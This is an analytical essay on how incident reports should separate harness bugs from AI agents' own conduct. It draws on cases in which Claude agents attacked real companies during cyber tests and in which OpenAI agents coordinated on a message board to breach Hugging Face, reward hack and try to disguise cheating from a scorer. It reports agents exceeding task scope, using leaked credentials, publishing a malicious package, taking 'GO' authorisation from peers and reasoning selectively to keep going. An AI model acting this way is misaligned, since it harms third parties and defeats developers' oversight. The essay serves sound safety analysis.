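# Circumvention or harness bug: attributing cause and intent in AI agent incident reports

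## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. In 2025 and 2026, developers and testing bodies published a series of incident reports about agents that did things nobody had meant them to be able to do, including breaking into outside companies' systems. Such a report has to give a cause. The agent may have worked around a control, somebody may have left a gap that the agent used, or both. What the agent knew while it acted is a separate question.

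Suppose a developer tests how well an agent can hack by setting it to work on a practice network, and tells it at the start that it has no internet access. Hours later, the agent is inside a server belonging to a real company unrelated to the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents like this, which Anthropic found in tests of its own Claude models. The person reporting such an incident might begin with "the agent escaped" or "the sandbox was misconfigured".

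Someone who writes "the agent escaped" is claiming that something was holding the agent in and that the agent got past it. Many readers will also take it to mean that the agent wanted out. If the report says "the sandbox was misconfigured" instead, the claim is that a person set something up wrongly, and many readers will conclude that the agent did nothing worth worrying about. The intrusion alone supports neither description. An investigator still has to find out whether the internet connection was open when the run began. If it was, the investigator needs to know who had opened it and why, and if it was closed, what the agent did to open it. The investigator also has to find out whether anyone had named the systems that were off limits, what signs the agent encountered that the server was real, and what it did after that.

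The exact wording of the instructions matters because a description of the environment doesn't forbid anything. "You have no internet access" is such a description, and when it is false, it gives the agent some reason to think that whatever it can reach belongs to the exercise. A prohibition such as "Do not touch anything outside the practice network" applies whether or not the network is sealed. Anthropic reports that in the three incidents the prompt contained the description and set no limit on where the agent could look for its target.

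### The parts of an agent run

A model only produces text. The *harness* is the software and settings around it, including the prompt, the tools, the network access, the program that scores the result and the command that stops the run. When a model outputs a request to read a file, the harness fetches the file and returns its contents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tests, records the steps and grades the results. An investigator can usually treat them as one, since a fault in either may explain an incident. The guide also notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together.

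A *harness bug* is a fault in the machinery surrounding the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a mild example in which a programming agent fails to correct a bug because its harness does not show it all the error messages. Anyone who looked only at the agent's work would think the agent had been careless.

A *guard* is any measure meant to prevent an action. Closed networks are guards, as are payment systems that require a manager's approval above a certain sum. An explicit instruction also counts, though it works only if the agent complies. *Circumvention* means getting past a guard that was in place, whether or not the agent knew it was doing so. A *sandbox* is a sealed-off computing environment, such as a virtual machine from which a program cannot reach the developer's other systems. A sandbox can block some connections and allow others,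 so a program inside it may still have internet access.

Many of the incidents arose in *capture-the-flag tasks*, security exercises in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the agent played an employee of an invented company and attacked that company's internal systems. The agent can choose its own method in these exercises. An attack in the transcript is not a sign of disobedience, because the agent was assigned to attack, but its choice of target needs explaining.

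The *transcript* is the record of one run: the agent's reasoning, its actions and the outputs it received. It differs from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end a transcript with "your flight has been booked" although the airline's database holds no reservation. The reasoning part of a transcript is the *chain of thought*, which the model writes before it acts or answers. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But models do not write down everything that shapes their actions, so a chain of thought with no sign of cheating is weaker evidence than one that contains a plan to cheat.

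### Three ways for a route to exist

**A guard was in place and the agent defeated it.** OpenAI disclosed a case of this kind in July 2026, when its agents left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined those agents' conduct. Every defeated guard has a weakness in hindsight, so a weakness alone does not make a case a misconfiguration. A rough test is whether an ordinary request would have gone through. If the agent first had to do something to the guard or find a way around it, then a guard was in place.

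**People believed a guard was in place, but it was missing.** Anthropic's three incidents are of this kind. The company and its contractor both thought the test machines had no internet connection, but the machines had one, so an ordinary request went through.

**Nobody intended a technical guard, and only instructions or norms set the limit.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered this situation in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them not to use it against real people. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project using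 invented identities. AISI maintains that this was not a sandbox escape, because the sandbox existed to protect the institute's own systems and no agent tried to break out of it. The institute explains that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed an instruction not to target real people.

One incident can contain more than one of these situations. In AISI's case, an agent also got around some of the outside platform's network restrictions, which is a defeated guard. Some runs also had a harness bug, a fault in the task prompt that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. Classifying each step of an incident is therefore safer than classifying the incident as a whole.

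The evidence for the classification also comes from different places. An investigator can establish from configuration files and network logs whether a guard was in place at the time of the incident. To find out whether anyone intended there to be one, the investigator will look in design notes, contracts and messages between the developer and its contractors. The transcript may not help with that question, because an agent can leave identical records whether the connection it finds was left open by mistake or by design.

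### The route and the agent's state of mind

How the route came to exist is a separate question from what the agent knew and was aiming at when it took the route. Writers often answer the first question and proceed as though they had answered both. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* does this. It points to the misconfigured connection, infers that no model had decided to break out, and adds that the environment had lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it". The open connection is good evidence that the agents had no need to break out, but it is no evidence of what they believed.

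Anthropic changed its judgement on this point. In July the company judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, after further experiments, it still traced the route to the same network misconfiguration, but it now also reported misalignment, saying that the agents had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had kept at the task even when this could lead to harm.

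In its wide sense, "misalignment" means a disposition to act against what developers or users want, and Anthropic used the word in roughly this sense in its September finding. Researchers in "model forensics", who investigate why a model acted as it did, use it more narrowly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay from that field, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic similarly distinguishes between a model that failed to recognise a harm and one that recognised it and went ahead. There are intermediate cases, such as going ahead while aware of a serious risk, but these two are enough to introduce the problem.

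Because the questions are separate, finding fault with the harness does not rule out fault elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a causal chain. Features of the system, such as its training and system prompt, and features of the context, such as the task and available tools, lead to errors in the agent's understanding or decisions, and those errors are the most immediate cause of the harm. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also wants investigators to trace the chain backwards. According to The Decoder, it wants them to ask which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

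*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a worked example of an incident with several possible causes. A financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The possible causes are poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, malicious instructions hidden in its input, an update to the model, and a weakness in the check on the transaction tool. The weak check would explain how the transaction got through, but an investigator would still need to find out which of the other four led the assistant to attempt it.

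The three situations and two states of mind combine to form a grid of six cells. In all of the grid's invented examples, a firm asks an agent to compile a sales report from a shared drive. The firm does not want the agent in the payroll folder, but the agent ends up reading payroll.

| How the route came to exist | The agent does not realise that the access is unwanted (mistake) | The agent realises it and goes ahead (misalignment, narrow sense) |
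|---|---|---|
| **Guard in place and defeated** | The folder is locked. The agent repairs faulty permissions across the whole drive, which unlocks payroll as well, and then reads the files as sales data. | The folder is locked. The agent reads the notice on it, writes that the report needs salary costs, and gets in with a manager's password. |
| **Guard believed in place but missing** | An administrator has locked an old copy by mistake. The firm has told the agent that it can open only what it is allowed to use, so it takes payroll to be allowed. | An administrator has locked an old copy by mistake. The agent finds a note closing payroll to agents, writes that the lock must have failed, and copies the figures. |
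| **No technical guard intended** | The firm has locked nothing and has asked the agent to leave personnel matters alone. The agent does not count salary totals as a personnel matter. | The firm has locked nothing and has asked the agent to leave personnel matters alone. The agent writes that salary totals are covered, and uses them to make the report fuller. |

Two of the cells are counterintuitive. The agent that repairs permissions defeated a working guard without knowing it, and "circumvention" is still the correct word. The agent that notices the failed lock didn't defeat a guard. A report that said "the folder was misconfigured" would be accurate about that case, but it would omit the most worrying fact, which is that the agent knew the lock had failed.

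### Why the repair depends on the diagnosis

Each row of the grid calls for different work on the harness. If an agent defeated a guard, engineers have to strengthen it. If a planned guard was missing, they have to install it and check that it is in place. Anthropic lists validating every internet path before a test among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. If nobody had planned a guard, someone has to decide whether to build one or at least write down the limit.

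The columns matter for a different reason, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* illustrates with a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that recognises destructive commands and holds them until a user approves should be enough. If the model meant to subvert the monitoring, it will get around the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive measures. Such a filter matches commands against known patterns, and there is usually more than one way to bring about the same result. Unlike a confused agent, an agent intent on that result has a particular reason to look for a command outside the patterns.

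That argument is slightly too simple, because a persistent agent may mistake the block for a technical fault and try another command without intending to subvert anything. The filter is enough only if the refusal makes clear that the action is unwanted and the agent responds to that information.

Two results mentioned in the same essay fit the general idea, though both involve instructions rather than a filter. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, broke an instruction to use only one specified tool when that tool was corrupted. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions said what to do if the tool failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated at puzzles, and the investigators found it very difficult to stop the cheating by changing the prompt. That difficulty does not establish that the model meant to defy anyone, because most of its cheating vanished when it played against a human.

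Engineers can close a gap in a network before they work out the agent's motives, because a properly closed network should stop confused and determined agents alike. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and AISI holds that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

Closing a hole blocks only one route, and the same model goes on to work elsewhere. Claude Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the model reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Anthropic but had deliberately been given access at AISI, so sealing Anthropic's test network would have changed nothing at AISI. Researchers quoted in general terms in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)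 expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. When an instruction is the only limit, containment depends on whether the agent follows it, and a developer who doesn't know why the agent crossed an earlier limit has little basis for predicting whether it will respect this one.

If a company mistakes an agent's confusion for subversion, it will impose heavy restrictions when a clearer prompt would have been enough, and its false alarm will make people less likely to believe the next warning. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will install the filter and stop investigating.

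## The view that the test environment failed

One explanation of Anthropic's incidents is that the test environment caused them. The developer told an agent to break into something, falsely told it that it had no internet access, and never specified the limits of the exercise. On this view, the agent did its job, and the people who built the test caused the practice attack to become a real one. Anthropic made the fullest case for this view on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

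### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

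BTW Media warns against dividing the three incidents by the 141,006 runs to get a rate, because the runs differed in model, configuration and date, and the total measures only how much Anthropic reviewed. The count of incidents was also too low. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes the fourth incident and adds detail on the other three. The prompt in the fourth had the same two defects as the others, the false statement and the missing scope.

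### What the four agents did

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a chat application belonging to an invented company, which had nearly the same name as a real one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the user's name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real firm's live website. It broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account, and stopped only when the site's server no longer responded. Three other runs of the same exercise went much the same way. Across the four runs, the agent obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found.

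Claude Mythos 5 read a document in its exercise suggesting that the invented company would install a certain software package that did not yet exist. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of the run trying to get an account there. It needed an email address and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to find money to pay for a number, then found a free email provider that worked. The package was online for less than an hour, during which 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's database.

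The third agent ran on an internal research model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Its target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the agent was still working. The agent went looking for it and spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, took the neighbouring machines for targets meant for other competitors, and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company. Later it recognised the name of a real business, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack.

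In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The agent understood that the task was now impossible and issued the command to abandon it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it explored, found a third party's machine, decided that the machine was part of the exercise, and gained administrator access. It changed settings there and read one person's private information. The session ended when the agent used up its text allowance.

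This last incident fits the environment view best of the four, because the agent did what its developer would have wanted and the harness did not let it stop. The broken stop command explains why the run continued, but it did not force the agent to attack anything, and it doesn't explain why the agent spent the extra time inside somebody else's computer.

Three of the agents also reached a dead end before they looked outside the test environment. They had lost their target or failed to get the flag from it. The exception is Mythos 5, which settled on its plan within the first 70 of almost 1,900 actions.

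### The case for a harness failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" by comparing them with OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had broken out, whereas Claude had used a path that was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point, noting that by Anthropic's account the models did not "escape". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later gave the same cause. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and that he mentioned time pressure.

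"Open" needs a slight qualification, because the agents had to look for the path. In Anthropic's September account, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found during the exercise, and the research model got online by routing its traffic through the target machines. Anthropic still attributes the path's existence to the misconfiguration in both cases.

The false statement in the prompt supports the environment view more strongly than the open connection does. Practice networks often include realistic details, because a test on an obviously fake company is weak evidence of what a model could do to a real one. A convincing website is therefore roughly what an agent should expect in such an exercise, and the prompt's false statement reinforced that expectation. Anthropic wrote in July that the prompt and the open connection together led its models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that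 the real systems were simulated. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a similar account of what the models believed. Anthropic also thought that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

The July report gives two further, weaker grounds. The first is that no agent pursued a goal of its own, since each was still trying to capture its flag. This is evidence against the fear that agents would use an open connection to serve a hidden aim, but it has little bearing on whether they knew the intrusion was unwanted. An employee who breaks the rules to finish an assigned job also has no goal beyond the job. The second ground is that no agent deliberately tried to escape or copy itself elsewhere. But the agents found a connection already open and had no need to force one, so these runs cannot show what they would have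 done on a closed network.

Evidence from other developers supports the environment view more strongly. Semafor reported that models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic's, had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes a spokesperson calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". EconoTimes, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Google confirmed a similar incident with one of its Gemini models in May. The four companies trained their models separately, but one contractor ran all the tests in which the models entered outside systems, so the contractor's set-up is the obvious place to look. The Next Web drew that conclusion about Anthropic's four cases, which it called a problem in the evaluation supply chain.

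Irregular's own explanation is narrower. Its investigation, as CTech reported, traced the various disclosures to a single scenario in which engineers had given an invented company a name that matched a real internet domain. That fits the Opus 4.7 incident and one at OpenAI, where a model mistook a real website for part of the simulation, according to the company's disclosure (quoted in Willison, 2026). But it cannot explain the package that Mythos 5 published or the research model's scan of 9,000 addresses. Anthropic says that each of its July incidents came from a different scenario, and only one of them depended on a shared name.

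CTech also reports Irregular as saying that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. If the same faulty set-up usually produced no intrusion, something else must have varied between runs. It may have been circumstance, such as whether the agent got stuck, or how the agent reasoned once it was stuck. The set-up made the intrusions possible, but these figures don't show why they happened in only some runs.

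Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that several outside experts thought agents sent to look for weaknesses could be expected to find and use a misconfiguration. They also thought monitoring would have allowed someone to stop the tests in time. Anthropic also includes watching the evaluation logs in real time in its list of measures that might have prevented the incidents.

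### Blameless post-mortems

Anthropic ends its July analysis by saying that many factors contributed but that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The phrase comes from software engineering, where a post-mortem is a written record of an incident, the damage it did, its causes and the steps meant to prevent it from happening again.

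Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large computer systems, defines a blameless postmortem as one whose writer identifies the contributing causes without indicting any person or team. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The reason for avoiding blame is that people who expect punishment will hide what went wrong. The rule in PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* is to ask how a mistake was made instead of who made it.

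Blameless reporting works well for the humans in the Irregular case. Blaming a careless engineer for choosing the company's name would not stop the next engineer from choosing another bad one. In a blameless report, investigators would ask why nobody compared the name with real domains, how Anthropic and Irregular came to misunderstand each other about the network, and why time was short.

Assuming that the agent also had good intentions leads to something very like the July verdict, in which Claude did the right thing with the information it had and the information was wrong. But the assumption exists so that frightened people will talk, not because an inquiry has found their intentions to be good. An agent's intentions are part of what the investigator is trying to find out, so assuming they were good would answer the question without investigating it.

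The other argument in Google's chapter, that "you can't 'fix' people" but can fix the systems around them, also doesn't apply to AI agents, because a developer can change a model by training it further. For the developer, the model is one of those systems. A blameless post-mortem of an agent incident should therefore list the agent's conduct and the training behind it among the contributing causes, in the same neutral tone as the network settings. Anthropic's "as if" is compatible with this because it concerns who will make the repairs, not what caused the damage.

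The practice has a limit even for people. O'Reilly's *Embracing the Human Elements* warns against judging decisions in hindsight, but adds that organisations must not ignore or tolerate gross negligence and harmful acts. Someone has to examine the conduct first to know whether the limit applies.

### An earlier case with two descriptions

OpenAI had faced the same ambiguity two years earlier. Its *o1 system card*, a safety report from September 2024, describes a capture-the-flag task given to an early version of o1-preview that had not received all its safety training. The agent was supposed to break into a practice machine, but a bug in the test infrastructure kept the machine from starting. The agent searched the network for the cause and found that a misconfiguration had left open the interface that controlled the practice machines. It briefly tried to repair the broken machine. When that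 failed, it used the interface to start a new copy of the machine with an instruction to print the flag.

Nobody was harmed, and OpenAI says that its security did not depend on the barrier that the misconfiguration opened. It classed the episode as "reward hacking", its term for a model finding an easier way to reach the goal when a task is underspecified or bugs have made it impossible. OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the troubleshooting it expects of a model. It also said that the behaviour reflected key elements of power seeking and of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to acquire the same useful means, such as money or access. When the assigned route proved impossible, the agent gathered more resources and used them to reach its goal in an unexpected way.

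Both descriptions are accurate, because the first is about harm and the second is about a pattern of behaviour. The pattern recurred in the research model's run in 2026, when the target was again dead, there was again an unplanned opening, and the agent again kept going. This time the opening led to a stranger's system, so the second description still applied but the incident could no longer be described as harmless.

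In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not seen the same reward hacking in its cybersecurity tests of o1, the successor to o1-preview. But it had also updated its evaluation method, so a reader cannot tell whether the model or the tests had improved.

### What the July report concedes

The main difficulty for the environment view comes from the report that argues for it. Anthropic says that in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the agent eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real did not make it stop in any of them. A belief that everything was simulated therefore cannot excuse these runs.

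According to Anthropic, the agents that recognised a real system and carried on did so because they assumed that it was part of the challenge. A defender of the view can reply that listing the systems in scope in the prompt would have corrected that assumption, and that leaving the list out was a human failure. This explains where the assumption came from, but the prompt's false statement that the agent had no internet access weakens the agent's excuse. An agent that still believes the statement can take what it finds for a simulation, but once it has discovered a real company's live website, it also knows that the prompt was wrong. The likeliest explanation is that whoever wrote the prompt did not expect the agent to get there, which is a reason to stop, or at least to find out more before deleting somebody's account.

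Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real-world attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. Anthropic said that the lengths to which the agent went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, and that a human participant would probably have realised from them that this was no longer just an evaluation. Anthropic also promised more training in this area, which suggests that it did not see the harness as the only problem.

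The July report cites the fact that the research model stopped as support for its verdict, but the same fact can be used against it. If a well-behaved agent stops when it recognises a real target, despite a false prompt and an open connection, then an agent that recognises one and continues has failed to do something the harness allowed. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, and its later resampling suggests that the research model may have stopped by luck. Neither point shows that the environment determined what the agents would do.

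AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs there, which an accidentally open connection cannot explain. The missing instruction about real people might explain them, but the environment view then depends on what the instructions left out, and how an agent fills such a gap depends on the agent as well as on whoever wrote the instructions.

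## The view that the agent's conduct is a cause in its own right

An open connection lets an agent reach outside systems, but the agent still has to act on them. Some investigators therefore count the agent's conduct as a cause alongside the faulty environment. A *but-for cause* is a factor without which an event would not have happened, and most accidents have several. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 agents could not have attacked a real company from a closed network. They would also have done less damage if they had stopped once they recognised that the company was real.

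The OpenAI incident supports this view most clearly. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously breaking into an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. Anthropic's January intrusion happened earlier but became public later.

### From a stuck agent to an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of capture-the-flag tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified vulnerability in a target program. The instructions told the agents to use only that vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and did not intend the agents to communicate. But the sandboxes shared an internal service from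 which the agents could install software packages.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the research model IM1, for "Internal Model 1". Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model".

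The message board at the centre of the incident began with an agent that could not do its task. After hours of work, it concluded that the named vulnerability could not give it the flag. It could have ended its run there, but on the evening of 8 July it used the package service to leave a message asking other agents for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages.

Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag without doing the task. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They began looking for ways to make a cheat pass as an honest solution, including tampering with their own transcripts. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check the method, so the agents could have passed by just submitting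 the flag.

By then, agents had also reached the internet by exploiting the package service. One of them noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. On 10 July, another agent found and shared working credentials that had leaked onto the public internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's systems that exposed data it had no right to see. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in.

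By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents had run commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

The agents chose to look for a cheat when the task seemed impossible, to try to disguise the cheat once they had one, and to use other people's credentials in the hope of learning how. None of this required a hidden goal, since passing the test was still their main aim. But the route was much less open than the one in Anthropic's tests, and the instructions had named the only permitted method.

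### Who joined, and what they knew about the limits

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, although some may have done so only briefly. This narrower figure is more useful for judging conduct.

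With that level of participation, it is hard to argue that a few odd runs went wrong among many good ones. But the 90% applies to agents already in a group devoted mainly to cheating, so it does not measure how often the model would attack somebody in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board, and those that found it were usually stuck and looking for a way to cheat. The 533 were also mostly copies of one model reading the same messages, so their decisions were far from independent.

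Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that exploiting outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question, so they cannot say what share of the 700 reasoned this way. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. At Anthropic, the Opus 4.7 agents had concluded that hacking the company they attacked was part of their task, which gave them an excuse that these agents lacked.

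A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others took part up to a point. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found in a compromised system. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed it used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

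The refusals are evidence that the environment alone did not determine what an agent would do, because agents in very similar circumstances, with access to the same board, made different decisions. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. An investigator can conclude that refusal was possible, but not that it was likely for this model.

### Fooling the scorer or finding the answers

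The two investigations emphasize different reasons why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and in its shorter account calls this a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues draw their evidence from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model read the agents' reasoning and labelled every motive it found. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.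 Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail.

The accounts differ less than the two summaries suggest. OpenAI also reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. It calls this a failed "metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned incorrectly about how the test would score them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives overlap. A record of another agent's successful run could supply a solution to copy or show what a scorer accepts.

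Some agents had no definite plan. The first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even failed attempts by earlier agents might contain something new, and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

The difference still matters for judging what the agents did. An agent that looks up an answer is taking a shortcut to the result it was asked for, but one that already has the answer and breaks into a company to learn how to disguise its source is also trying to defeat the check on its work. The fixes differ too, because keeping solutions out of reach would not stop an agent from going after information about the scorer.

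METR and Redwood's account also weakens the excuse that the tasks were impossible. Impossibility explains why an agent couldn't get the flag honestly, but not why an agent that already had the flag kept going. That agent kept going because it had a false belief about the scorer and was willing to deceive it. The belief was an understandable mistake, since it came from a public paper, but the willingness to deceive was part of the agents' conduct.

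### OpenAI's causal account

OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It uses "misalignment" in the wide sense.

The figures on persistence are the most informative. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

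These figures support both views. An impossible task is a fault in the test, and given the 93%, there would probably have been far less traffic on the board without such tasks. But agents will also get stuck in ordinary work, where files go missing and requests turn out to be impossible. How an agent responds is a fact about the agent that a developer needs to know, even if the developer caused the difficulty.

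OpenAI illustrates the adoption of goals with an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent next wrote in its reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" No one at OpenAI had authorised the attack, and the second agent had no right to approve it.

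OpenAI then looked for the origins of these habits in training. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, after briefly asking itself whether this was allowed and deciding, "We just need solve. Fine." Training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that the rate of attempts to probe the surrounding systems beyond the limits of the task rose over one training run that contributed to IM1.

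Agents had also communicated without authorisation earlier, during training. In May, one needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents had a proper tool for communicating and benefited from using it. The severe forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to IM1.

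If this account is correct, earlier harness bugs helped produce the conduct seen in July, because faulty training tasks had rewarded the agents for finding ways around obstacles. This is fair support for blaming the environment, but it concerns the training environment, not the July test. The model carried what it had learned into later tests, so repairing the July test would not have removed the habit.

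A simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, built by Anthropic, also supports this view. None of the production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a variant it had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out regularly. All the models had the same opportunity, so the difference came from the models.

### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic revised its judgement of its own incidents in two steps. Those incidents had seemed to be the best evidence for blaming the environment. On 31 August, the company described a "failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The two issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In its fuller assessment of 9 September, Anthropic called them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

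In that assessment, Anthropic withdrew the main claim behind its July verdict, that Claude had mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It had since read the transcripts more closely, rerun the models from points within them, and examined the models' internal activity.

Mythos 5 is the main example of *biased reasoning*, the selective reading of evidence to justify carrying on. When it found signs that it was on the real internet, it several times noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. If the difference had mattered to its decision, it would have had a reason to settle the question before publishing a malicious package. In Anthropic's later experiments, making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change Mythos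 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

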